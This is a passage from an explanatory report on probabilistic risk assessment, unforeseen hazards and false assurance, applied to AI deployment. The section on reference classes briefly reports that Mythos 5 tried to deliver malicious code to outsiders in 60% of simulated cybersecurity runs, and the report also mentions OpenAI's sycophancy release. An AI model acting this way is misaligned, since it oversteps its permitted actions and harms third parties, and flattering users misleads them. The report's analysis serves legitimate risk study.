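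The altered model represents the known risk, and the original represents the total risk. Just before the Challenger flight, the total was about five times the known risk. If the total was still about 1 in 12, a detailed assessment at the time would have given about 1 in 60. By the 87th flight, the ratio had fallen to about 3.

This ratio comes from a thought experiment, since nobody carried out such an assessment in 1986. Engineers had seen foam strikes and damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights, but NASA had not treated either as a serious enough threat. Much of the factor of 5 therefore reflects known problems that people underestimated rather than causes that nobody had imagined, and a better hazard search might not have reduced it. The ratio also depends on which entries Benjamin and colleagues chose to change. They changed only the two that had led to disasters, although other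 entries may also have depended on knowledge that engineers gained from flights.

### Ratios for other rockets

Benjamin and colleagues could use actual failure rates for uncrewed rockets because launches had failed often enough. Worldwide, 390 of 4,378 attempts failed between 1957 and 1999. A new rocket's failure rate usually drops quickly at first, as engineers find and fix unexpected faults, and then declines more slowly. Benjamin and colleagues treat the slow decline as the known risk and extend that trend back to the first launch.

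For the closely related Soviet rockets Molniya and Soyuz, the fitted curves after n launches are

total risk = 0.72 × e^(−0.018n)

known risk = 0.073 × e^(−0.0009n)

At the first launch, n is zero, so the ratio is 0.72/0.073, or about 10. The total halves about every 40 launches. The same approach gives a ratio of about 3 for the American Atlas and 1 for Delta. Most of the unforeseen failures had already happened before Delta first flew. Its designers had started from an earlier rocket, Thor, which failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

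The weakness is the assumption that failures which disappear quickly had unknown causes. Soviet engineers worked under extreme time pressure, so some early failures could have come from known faults that they had no time to fix. The curves don't show what a programme's engineers knew at the start.

### Multiplying the known risk

Benjamin and colleagues turn these ratios into a guide for new systems. An analyst calculates the known risk, decides which past programme the new one resembles, and adds a multiple of the known risk to cover everything else.

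| Kind of project | Based on | Amount to add |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk that has levelled off | All four programmes after 125 flights | Nothing |
| Little time pressure, safety first, familiar technology | Delta | About 1 times the known risk |
| Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least as important as safety | Atlas | About 2 times |
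| Significant time pressure, hierarchical management, new technology | Shuttle | About 4 times |
| Extreme time pressure, schedule well ahead of safety, technology far beyond experience | Molniya and Soyuz | Up to 9 times |

Adding four times the known risk brings the total to five times the known risk. Delta's ratio of 1 would imply adding nothing, so the recommendation for similar projects is more cautious than the launch record implies.

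At the hospital with the AI assistant, the first estimate was 0.1 harmful events a year. Applying the Shuttle's margin would raise the estimate to 0.5, but the actual rate rose to 1.0 because the pharmacists' attention faded. Only the largest margin in the table would have been enough, and the hospital was not under the kind of pressure, as in the early space race, that would have justified using it.

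The method also assumes that unknown risks grow and shrink with known ones. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by pointing out that good fixes often protect against more than the problem that prompted them. After Columbia, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs would also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow fix wouldn't give this wider protection. If engineers remove only one listed cause that made up half of the known risk, the formula also halves the allowance for unknown causes, although those causes are still there.

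With a proportional margin, a system can also look safer because the search for risks was poor. Suppose a careful team finds risks that add up to 1 in 1,000, and a careless team assessing the same system finds only 1 in 5,000. If both multiply by five, the careful team reports 1 in 200 and the careless team 1 in 1,000. A regulator would have to judge how thorough each search was before choosing a margin, but the guide's categories describe the project and its management, not the quality of the assessment.

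### Starting from a belief about the total

In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) add an event called "unknown failure causes" to the fault tree and join it to the known causes with an OR gate. This event resembles the leak term that Murray and colleagues set to zero in their cyberattack models. To estimate the event's probability, Everett and Dezfuli start with what people believe about the system's total failure rate, based on experience with similar systems.

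Let Pₜ be the total probability of failure, Pₖ the part from known causes and Pᵤ the part from unknown causes. If known and unknown causes are independent, then

Pₜ = Pₖ + Pᵤ − Pₖ × Pᵤ

which rearranges to

Pᵤ = (Pₜ − Pₖ) / (1 − Pₖ)

Suppose experience suggests a total failure probability of 0.3, while the PRA finds only 0.1. Then

Pᵤ = (0.3 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.22

Unknown causes are therefore more than twice as likely as known ones to make the system fail. The probability of failure from unknown causes is slightly more than the difference of 0.2 because both kinds of cause could occur on the same occasion.

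Everett and Dezfuli use launch vehicles to show where the belief could come from. The failure rates of past rockets levelled off at around 1 in 200, so they think a new design is unlikely to do better than 1 in 500. If the designers' PRA gave a result of 1 in 5,000, an analyst using this method would attribute most of the risk to causes missing from the model. The careless team in the earlier example would not benefit in the same way under this method, because a shorter list of known causes would leave more of the total for unknown ones.

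The independence assumption is questionable, because a rushed inspection could miss a known fault and an unknown one on the same day. Everett and Dezfuli argue that engineers will have investigated the known causes well enough for any remaining ones to be unrelated, but they recognise that poor safety management could make both probabilities higher than analysts think. In their worked example, they therefore assume that errors in the two estimates are perfectly correlated. With a spread of values around 0.3 and 0.1, the average probability for unknown causes is 0.23, close to the simple calculation.

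Another difficulty is that a PRA's result should itself change what people believe about the total risk. To allow for this, Everett and Dezfuli estimate what fraction of the total risk an assessment usually finds, and use Bayes' theorem to revise the original belief. Their example assumes about 30%, so a PRA that finds a risk of 0.1 implies a total of about 0.33. This fraction is the inverse of the historical multiplier, so finding 30% of the risk means underestimating it by a factor of 3.3. The Shuttle's factor of 5 corresponds to finding 20%.

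This method has the advantage of taking a system's successes into account. A hundred uneventful flights barely change an ordinary PRA, which takes most of its data from individual components. But they make a large unknown cause less likely, so an analyst using this method can lower the allowance for unknown causes as the system builds up a record of success.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

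Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, address very small probabilities, such as the risk that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. A calculation that gives one in a billion is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. They therefore include the chance that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound,

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

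General Electric's shutdown estimate shows how much this can matter. The company's figure was about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Suppose there was just 1 chance in 1,000 that its reasoning was wrong, and that in this case the true probability was 1 in 1,000, the value AEC staff preferred. The second term is then

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The corrected probability is one in a million, about 400 million times General Electric's figure. It depends almost entirely on how likely the argument is to be wrong and what would happen if it were. Making the company's figure a thousand times smaller would hardly change the result.

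The correction is much milder for less extreme estimates. Suppose someone in 1975 gave the Reactor Safety Study a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and thought that in that case the core-melt rate would be 1 in 2,000. The corrected rate is

0.9 × 1/20,000 + 0.1 × 1/2,000 ≈ 1/10,500

This is about twice the original estimate, which is a useful adjustment but still less than the factor of 4 that experience suggests.

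The accelerator could be safe even if the physicists' proof contained a mistake, so an analyst has to estimate the risk without relying on the proof. For an unprecedented disaster, there may be little evidence on which to base that estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula shows which judgements the analyst needs to make, but it can't supply them.

### Which reference class fits a new AI system?

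All three corrections rely on a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the new one that we can learn from them. Rocket engineers have a good reference class because rockets do much the same job, failed launches are easy to detect, and engineers investigate each failure before trying again. Even so, the ratios ranged from 1 to 10.

Past versions of an AI system are the obvious comparison for a new one, but their average may be a poor guide to any single version because behaviour can differ so much between versions. In the simulated cybersecurity tasks that followed AISI's July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. AISI had also relied on experience with earlier models when it gave its agents internet access.

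The table of margins is no easier to apply. Many AI developers work under time pressure and scale up their technology faster than anyone comes to understand it, which would put them in one of the last two rows. But under the first row, a system needs no margin after 125 uses if its risk has levelled off, and a public chatbot reaches 125 conversations almost at once. A conversation may test only a tiny part of what a model can do, and any failure may go unnoticed, whereas a launch tests the whole rocket.

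Analysts could instead use a broader class, such as new technologies that their developers didn't fully understand, including early reactors, the Shuttle and the first Soviet rockets. This would suggest multiplying risk estimates by roughly 4 to 10. The multiplier is a reasonable warning against taking a calculated risk at face value, but its usefulness depends on the estimate it multiplies. It corrects estimates that came from detailed engineering models and decades of component data. Current AI risk models often rest on expert judgement about a few scenarios, so their shortfall could be much larger. It could also be smaller if the experts already allow for surprises, and the multiplier would then count the same uncertainty twice.

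### Does the allowance show where to look?

Adding a margin to the total risk doesn't help engineers identify what they have missed. Multiplying the Shuttle's known risk by five in 1985 would have given NASA reason to expect more accidents, but not to examine the rocket seals. The higher estimate might still have changed the decision to fly, or led NASA to give the crew a way to escape, which would have helped whatever the cause of an accident.

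Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's correction focuses on the argument behind a risk estimate. They distinguish mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model built from it and in the calculation, and a reviewer can check for each separately. Those checks could reveal that analysts wrongly assumed two failures were independent, but they would not directly identify a faulty valve.

Everett and Dezfuli also claim that their method can guide the search for unknown causes, because analysts can add an unknown-cause event to any part of the fault tree and search hardest where the allowance is largest. For a rocket with a proven engine and entirely new guidance software, most of the allowance would probably go to the software. But the allowances come from the analysts' own beliefs, so a dangerous engine that nobody suspects will get a small one.

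At the hospital, the method could have been useful. The first week's test suggested that pharmacists missed 2% of dangerous proposals. Suppose the team had also looked up how often people miss errors when they check the work of a reliable machine, and had settled on 20% as a reasonable total. The allowance for unknown causes at that step would have been

(0.20 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.18

That is nine times the known miss rate, which suggests the problem lies in the pharmacists' check rather than with the assistant or the nurses. The team would still have had to work out why people miss so many errors, but it could have started by watching the pharmacists work and repeating the test after a few months.

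## Do quantified risk estimates give false assurance?

A risk estimate gives false assurance if it leaves people more confident in a system's safety than the evidence warrants. The argument that quantified estimates do this has four premises:

1. The model behind the estimate omits some causes of harm.
2. Readers of the estimate don't notice what is missing.
3. The number makes them more confident than they should be.
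4. They then accept more risk, or search less for hazards.

A risk estimate can be far too low without misleading anyone, because engineers who know that their model is incomplete can allow for what it leaves out. The argument that estimates give false assurance therefore depends as much on how people read them as on how analysts make them.

### What the models leave out

Reactor and rocket records show that risk models can omit important causes. Leveson, who developed STPA, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that many omissions come from PRA's focus on component failures. In her view, this focus usually leaves out accidents in which every component works as designed. A design error affects PRA's estimate only indirectly, through failure rates from earlier equipment that may have had a different design. This is a particular problem for software, because all software faults are design faults.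 Leveson considers the usual methods unsuitable for systems that depend on software or on people making complex decisions.

One of Leveson's examples is a US Air Force system with a relief valve and a backup. An operator commanded the main valve to open, and the indicator lights came on even though the valve had stayed shut. Engineers had wired the lights to show that power had reached the valve, not that it had moved. The operator saw no need to open the backup, and the system exploded. In an extensive probabilistic risk assessment, analysts had correctly estimated a low probability of both valves failing together, but they had not considered the wiring. Leveson adds that if they had noticed the wiring problem, they should have rewired the lights rather than estimated the probability of the error.

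Leveson also objects to treating failures as independent. Before the gas leak at Bhopal in India, a scrubber, a flare tower, water spouts and a refrigeration unit were all out of operation at once. Leveson thinks a PRA would probably have treated this as an unlikely coincidence, but traces the failures to management and engineering decisions that had common causes.

Precise figures can make it hard to notice that an analysis has missed some types of failure. Jack Crawford, who spent 17 years assessing weapon safety in Britain and Australia, describes a case in *What's Wrong with the Numbers?* (2001). A weapon's designers predicted that an electromechanical device would have 9.116 mechanical failures per billion operating hours. In a test of a system with four of these devices, two failed before the four had run for a combined hour, each in a way the designers had not analysed.

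Three risk analysts, Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002), replied to Crawford in *From Our Readers*. They agree that most PRAs cover equipment that stops running but leave out equipment that runs without doing its job, such as an air conditioner that fails to cool a control room. However, they point out that analysts can model the second kind of failure, and that many nuclear PRAs include it. If an assumption turns out to be false, they blame whoever applied the PRA outside its limits, not the method.

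This is a fair defence of what PRA can do, but it doesn't help a reader who can't tell which assumption has failed. For example, nothing in the hospital's calculation would have shown that its miss rate was out of date. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) likewise argues that separating good risk assessments from bad ones is a useful defence only if reviewers can reliably find the flaws in a particular assessment.

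The two sides disagree less about what quantitative risk assessment leaves out than their tone suggests. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) defends the method but lists software, safety culture, design errors and operators who make an accident worse among the things it handles badly or not at all. He credits analysts for not inventing failure rates for software.

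### The car that would not start

The best-known evidence on whether readers notice omissions comes from *Fault Trees*, a 1978 paper by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein. They showed students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". The instructions warned that the main branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

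One group of 93 students saw the whole tree. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, each saw a tree with three of the main branches removed. A student who allowed for the missing branches would have moved their share of the failures to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the study with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

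| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "All other problems" if nothing were forgotten | Actual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems" and 39.0% to the starting, ignition and mischief branches. When those branches disappeared, "all other problems" rose by only 6.2 percentage points, so about 16% of the missing share ended up where it belonged:

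(14.0 − 7.8) / 39.0 ≈ 0.16

The same calculation gives 28% for the other group of students and 41% for the mechanics. All the groups moved the rest to the branches they could still see. Battery problems, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2% among the students in the first row.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because on the same shortened tree the mechanics accounted for 41% of the missing share and the students for 16%, though the mechanics still missed more than half. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

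In another experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures overall to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. This is close to false assurance in the strict sense, because leaving out causes made the car seem more reliable. The incomplete list had this effect even though the researchers gave no one a risk estimate.

The way analysts divide up a fault tree also affects people's judgments. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two, while adding detail to the branches had only small effects. A risk report that divides hardware faults into five categories and puts all software faults in one could therefore draw attention away from software, even if the report omits no faults.

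These experiments show that a general warning and an "other" category are weak protection, even for people who know the subject. They don't show how a regulator would read a PRA, because the participants were answering questions about a car, whereas a regulator may have months to study a plant and can ask its engineers what they left out.

### Why missing causes stay out of mind

The obvious explanation is availability, the tendency to judge something as common if examples come to mind easily. The word "ignition" reminds people of ignition faults, but "all other problems" doesn't remind them of anything in particular. Russo and Kolzow tested this explanation against two others in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994).

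One explanation was ambiguity. A loose battery cable, for example, could count as a battery fault or a starting-system fault. If the starting-system branch is missing, a person may reasonably assign the cable to the battery, so forgetting doesn't account for all of the shift. The other was credibility, since people might assume that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. The researchers varied the credibility of the story that accompanied the tree, observed which causes people could think of, and separately checked how they sorted them.

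Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the effect, which suggests that making a report look less authoritative would not help readers notice its gaps.

Asking readers to list missing causes before they judge how complete a report is can backfire. In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who came up with more causes of failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who came up with fewer. Finding many causes was harder, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare.

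People who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they still didn't fully correct for the missing branches. They also relied more on the causes they had recalled and less on how hard it felt to recall them. A hospital manager asked for ten ways a patient could be harmed that aren't on a list might struggle after four and decide that the list was nearly complete. A pharmacist would be more likely to treat those four as evidence that the list was incomplete. It would therefore make sense to ask people who know the work, and to request a few examples instead of a long list.

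### Does a number make people more confident?

People are often overconfident when they put numbers on their own beliefs. Slovic and colleagues report experiments in which people gave ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing the right answer. The answer fell outside the range 20% to 50% of the time, instead of 2%. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If each range really had a 50% chance and the estimates were independent, all seven would miss only once in 128 times, but engineers who learned the same theories may well make the same mistake.

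According to Slovic and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study set its error bounds using the same procedure that had produced overconfidence in experiments. This supports the view that published ranges are often too narrow, but it doesn't show that numbers cause the overconfidence. The embankment engineers might have been just as confident if they had written "the foundation should hold". To test the effect of the number, researchers would have to give two groups of readers the same analysis, with a numerical estimate in one version and a verbal conclusion in the other, and compare how confident the readers were. These studies didn't do this.

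People can also be overconfident when nobody has quantified the risk. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, and a congressional committee blamed engineers who were certain they had solved the many problems that arose during construction. Slovic and colleagues note that engineers typically didn't calculate failure probabilities for new dams, even though about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled. That figure would probably have made the engineers less confident. The Reactor Safety Study made nuclear experts less confident, since it put the chance of a core melt far higher than most of them had assumed.

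A detailed analysis can even frighten its audience. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who explains each way radioactive waste could escape from a salt bed and why it is improbable. Listeners might go home thinking they had never realised so much could go wrong. Whether an estimate reassures people seems to depend on what they already believed.

### Do people then take more risk?

The clearest evidence that estimates change decisions comes from nuclear regulation. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, accused the NRC of letting plant owners cut back on tests and inspections on the basis of flawed risk assessments. The group said the assessments assumed that plants had no design problems, although owners reported hundreds every year.

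Apostolakis agrees that PRA leads regulators to relax requirements, but regards this as a benefit. He says regulators first act on the weaknesses that a PRA reveals. Much later, they also accept its evidence that some rules add little to safety. The American nuclear industry took about 25 years to reach that stage. He cites an NRC study that found only 1% of the design violations reported in 1998 had any significance for safety.

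These figures don't settle the dispute. Most violations may be harmless, but if 1% of 500 a year mattered, that would still be five. The Union of Concerned Scientists' case shows that estimates led to fewer checks, but to show false assurance, critics would also need to show that a discontinued test would have caught something the PRA had left out.

Leveson gives another example in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019). A risk matrix is a grid that sorts events by severity and likelihood, usually into broad categories such as "remote" and "improbable". Leveson's team applied STPA to the positioning system of a new naval vessel and compared the results with the official risk assessment. The navy ignored the STPA results and put the vessel into service based on the official assessment. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine, and Leveson writes that the cause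 sounds like a scenario the STPA had identified.

This case nearly fits the whole argument, since an assessment missed a cause, people relied on the assessment, and an accident followed. But it is a single anecdote from the developer of the rival method, and it omits what the officials believed and whether a different likelihood rating would have delayed the vessel. If the official assessment used verbal categories, as risk matrices usually do, any false assurance came from words such as "improbable" as much as from numbers.

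The same uncertainty affects one of Crawford's examples. Before the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the estimated chance of success was 98.5%. The rocket exploded after 40 seconds, and the inquiry found that its design had made the explosion certain. But Crawford offers no evidence that a lower estimate would have led anyone to find the flaw.

Sometimes an estimate has no effect on decisions. Apostolakis says that NASA did "very little, if anything" with its early figures for the Shuttle, because its traditional safety requirements stayed in force whatever the results. He wants decisions to be "risk-informed", with estimates as one input among several, rather than "risk-based". If organisations follow that rule, a mistaken estimate can do less damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists essentially complains that an estimate can still be the deciding factor against a useful inspection.

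### The case for putting numbers on risk

Safety decisions depend on probabilities even when no one calculates them. Apostolakis points out that traditional safety analysis also has to deal with probabilities but leaves them unstated. Engineers add a backup or a safety margin to make an accident less likely without knowing by how much, and regulators then declare that the plant poses no "undue risk".

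Suppose the hospital expects its AI assistant to prevent four harmful dosing errors a year. If its managers approve the assistant in order to make patients safer, they are assuming that it will cause fewer than four. Writing this assumption down lets a sceptical pharmacist challenge it. But the decision implies only an upper limit, so the managers don't need a precise estimate if they have good reason to think the true figure is well below four.

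Numbers also make disagreements easier to see. The Union of Concerned Scientists noted that the Callaway and Wolf Creek plants were built to be identical, yet some events were estimated to be 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. Watts Bar appeared to be 13 times more likely to have an accident than its sister plant, until a recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two. The group used these comparisons as evidence against risk assessment, and they do show that the figures were unreliable. But nobody could have noticed the inconsistency if each owner had only written that its plant was adequately safe. Murray and colleagues published their estimates of AI-enabled cyberattacks partly to expose disagreements.

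Another benefit is that building a PRA can reveal weaknesses which other reviews have missed. Apostolakis gives three examples:

- The Reactor Safety Study identified a way for radioactive material to bypass the containment building, which traditional analysis had not found.
- FMEA of the Shuttle's auxiliary power units produced 313 scenarios, of which 106 went on a list of critical items. A later PRA attributed 99% of the risk of losing the crew or vehicle to just 20 scenarios, and two of these were not on the critical list.
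- At an incinerator for chemical weapons in Tooele, Utah, a PRA showed that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock that fed the furnace. Engineers added a vent and limited how long anything could stay inside.

It is less clear how much the numbers contributed. Analysts could have traced the route past the containment building with a diagram alone. Probabilities mattered more for the power units, because they showed which 20 scenarios to work on first. Rae and colleagues believe that risk assessment done well probably helps people design safer systems, although they searched for empirical evidence and found very little either way. They reject the stronger claim that its estimates are accurate enough to decide whether a system is acceptable. When an accident is rare, people are also slow to learn from experience that an estimate is wrong.

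Defenders often reply that rankings are more reliable than totals. Vesely and colleagues say that the relative importance of causes is usually less uncertain than the total. In the first week of the hospital's fault tree, for example, skipped calculations contributed three times as much to missed errors as wrong weights did (1.5% against 0.5%). Six months later the total risk was ten times higher, but skipped calculations were still the larger contributor, by a wider margin.

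Rankings stay correct if analysts underestimate every cause by a similar factor, or if the largest cause is also the one they underestimate most. If analysts understand hardware well and software poorly, software faults will rank too low, and causes that nobody listed won't be ranked. If twin plants' estimates for the same event can differ by a factor of 10 or 20, as at Callaway and Wolf Creek, their owners may also disagree about which event to address first.

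### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that people are strongly biased towards treating a quantified risk as more valid than a qualitative one, even when the number is only a guess. They think experts turn vague fears about AI into precise-looking probabilities, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

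A forecaster could base a probability of human extinction from AI on past cases, but nothing similar enough has happened. Another basis is a theory, such as astronomers use to estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts from the laws of physics and thousands of small impacts. No such theory exists for the progress and control of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a record of good forecasting. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the skilled forecasters gave figures close to zero.

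A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very unlikely risks are accurate. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million risk as 10,000 times more likely than it is. Yet with a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of showing that the other forecaster was better.

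Kapoor and Narayanan worry mostly about false alarm, not false assurance. They think forecasters have many reasons to overestimate the risk from AI, including that people who fear AI are more likely to study it. They also fear that high estimates will lead governments to restrict AI development, which they oppose. Worries about false alarm and false assurance both assume that a number makes people more confident than the evidence allows. Kapoor and Narayanan complicate that assumption with an example of how differently people can read the same number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing a 15% chance of catastrophe as optimistic.

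In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Kapoor and Narayanan can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase the risk. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asks whether policies should also help if it is high. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that anyone who wants to limit people's freedom has to justify the probabilities behind the proposal. This principle puts the burden of proof on those proposing restrictions, whereas nuclear regulators put it on the plant's owner, who has to show that the plant is safe enough before it can run.

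A former reliability engineer at the oil company ExxonMobil defends rough numbers in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Engineers in that industry often sort risks by order of magnitude, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, because this is enough to decide what needs attention. The essay takes 5% to 10% as the chance of human extinction from AI, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton decided during the Manhattan Project that he would leave if the chance of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Even if the survey's lower figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about 17 times Compton's limit:

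(0.05 / 1,000) / 0.000003 ≈ 17

Rough categories avoid false precision, but they don't help when the underlying estimate has no basis. Kapoor and Narayanan would object to the survey itself, and its estimate could be off by more than a factor of a thousand. The engineer's argument works best against someone who accepts that the experts know something and doubts only the exact figure.

The engineer also wants AI companies to state their residual risk, the risk that remains after all their safeguards, but had not seen a major company do so. A published figure would let outsiders examine the reasoning behind a release. It could also become the kind of reassuring number that Leveson and Crawford distrust, especially if a company calculated it from a short list of scenarios.

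### Clean red-team reports and completed hazard analyses

Much of the false-assurance argument also applies to assessments without probabilities. The car experiments are the best evidence for this, because the incomplete trees contained no numbers. A hazard analysis that lists 50 hazards and a safeguard for each could similarly lead readers to overlook a hazard it omits. Rae and colleagues think many of the flaws in quantified assessments are probably just as common in qualitative ones. Leveson accepts that even a rigorous process such as STPA can't guarantee completeness.

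A red-team report that describes no serious failures could mislead readers more than a risk estimate does. A PRA that gives a core-melt rate of 1 in 20,000 a year at least reminds readers that core melts can happen, while a clean red-team report describes no serious failure for them to picture. It may also describe the search by the number of testers and hours, which measure effort rather than coverage. Readers can't derive an upper limit on the failure rate from the result, because the search was targeted. Good test results can also outweigh a justified worry without any risk estimate, as they did in OpenAI's sycophancy release.

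Numerical estimates carry one extra danger because people can compare them with a limit. If a regulator accepts anything below one accident in a million hours, an estimate of 0.8 in a million seems to settle whether the risk is acceptable. With a list of hazards, somebody still has to look at the hazards and judge, perhaps poorly, whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Better ways to report an estimate

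The simplest improvement is to report a range. Vesely and colleagues call a decision-maker who uses only a single value "misinformed", and say that the range in a good PRA often spans a factor of 10 or more where knowledge is poor. A range is most useful when compared with the limit the system must meet. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system with an estimated 0.8 dangerous faults per million flight hours and a limit of 1. If the estimate could be too low by more than 0.2, the system may exceed the limit.

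But a range usually covers only what is in the model, and the hospital's actual rate rose well above the top of its range. A narrow range might even make readers more confident, because it looks as if the analysts have dealt with the uncertainty.

Analysts can also state what they left out. The car experiments suggest that a general warning, such as "other causes may exist", would do little good, since the students had a similar one. A specific statement, such as "we tested the pharmacists only in their first week", should work better because it gives readers something definite to think about. This is an inference from the experiments on availability, and such statements help only with omissions the analysts know about.

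Risk researchers also recommend rating the strength of the knowledge behind an estimate. Wilson and colleagues explain that assessors can rate it strong, moderate or weak after considering their data, methods, assumptions and theories. The rating is separate from the quality of the work. A careful team with little data should call its knowledge weak, but its report may still be better than one from a team that has more data and hides its assumptions.

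An assessor can give a strength-of-knowledge rating alongside a range of probabilities, such as a 25% to 50% chance that an AI model gives a wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues suggest explaining this range with coin tosses. The assessor thinks a wrong answer is at least as likely as heads twice in a row, and no more likely than heads on a single toss. They report some agreement among specialists that strength-of-knowledge ratings make probabilities more informative and trustworthy than other descriptions of uncertainty do. They also say that the best way to communicate risk is still an open question. Their AI Risk Report Card, a standard format for reporting such judgements, still needs testing with readers.

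Wilson and colleagues reviewed research on the fairness of AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results included no estimate of how much they might vary.

Leveson would replace likelihood with the strength of the available controls. The strongest controls eliminate a cause through design. The next strongest make the cause less likely, followed by those that detect the problem and limit the damage. The weakest rely only on training and procedures. This avoids guessing a probability for software or human behaviour, but analysts must assume that stronger controls make accidents less likely. They also have to identify a cause before they can rate the controls on it.

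The hospital could have reported its first estimate in any of these ways:

| Form of report | What the hospital could have written | Would it have led anyone to check for fading attention? |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 0.1 harmful events a year | Unlikely |
| Range | 0.01 to 0.35 harmful events a year | Unlikely, because the range describes only the first week |
| Stated omission | We have not tested pharmacists after months of use | Probably |
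| Strength of knowledge | Moderate for the first week, weak for later months | Probably, if the team rated the two periods separately |
| Strength of controls | Careful checking depends on training and procedures | Possibly, because it identifies a weak safeguard |

Stating what the hospital hadn't tested is the easiest of these, and it leads directly to a remedy, which is to repeat the test. The hospital could go further and give the estimate an expiry date. *Quantitative Risk Assessments Are Useful but Have Limitations*, a summary of an oil-industry paper in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, warns of a mismatch between the risks companies manage on paper and those in their actual operations. If the hospital's estimate had expired after three months, the managers would have had to measure the pharmacists' miss rate again before relying on the estimate any longer.

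## What do AI developers and regulators do about unforeseen hazards?

AI developers mostly test for hazards they have already named, and their published safety policies commit them to very little searching for others. The European Union's code for advanced AI models requires companies to look for hazards beyond a fixed list, while California's law covers only three kinds of catastrophe.

### What 210 safety benchmarks test for

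A safety benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing AI models. For their survey, Yu and colleagues searched conference papers and preprints for benchmarks whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "safety", "bias" or "adversarial". Two of the researchers independently labelled the same ten items and discussed every difference, and the team then tightened its definitions. The researchers divided the full set among themselves and cross-checked one another's labels. They found no new patterns after the first 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure.

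| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example of what they test |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 | Toxic answers to a fixed set of prompts |
| Expected but not yet understood | 33 | New jailbreaks found by a search program |
| Understood in another field but overlooked in safety testing | 5 | Errors on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Surprising behaviour when several models interact |

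Perez and colleagues had a language model write tests, which revealed behaviours nobody had set out to find. LLMArena put several models together and found herding, in which models follow one another's choices.

The proportions are rough, because collecting benchmarks until no new patterns appear is a good way to find the different kinds but not to measure how common each one is. Relabelling three borderline cases could more than double the last count. But no plausible relabelling would change the main result that about four in five benchmarks test for known risks.

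That is partly because a benchmark needs repeatable questions and a rule for marking the answers, and both are much easier to write for a failure somebody has already described. Expert red teams and auditing agents do more of the open-ended work, and most of it never becomes a benchmark. The survey is therefore better evidence about what a good benchmark score means than about how hard people in the field look for unforeseen failures.

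The benchmarks don't do much to quantify risk either. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of them rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

### What twelve developers promise

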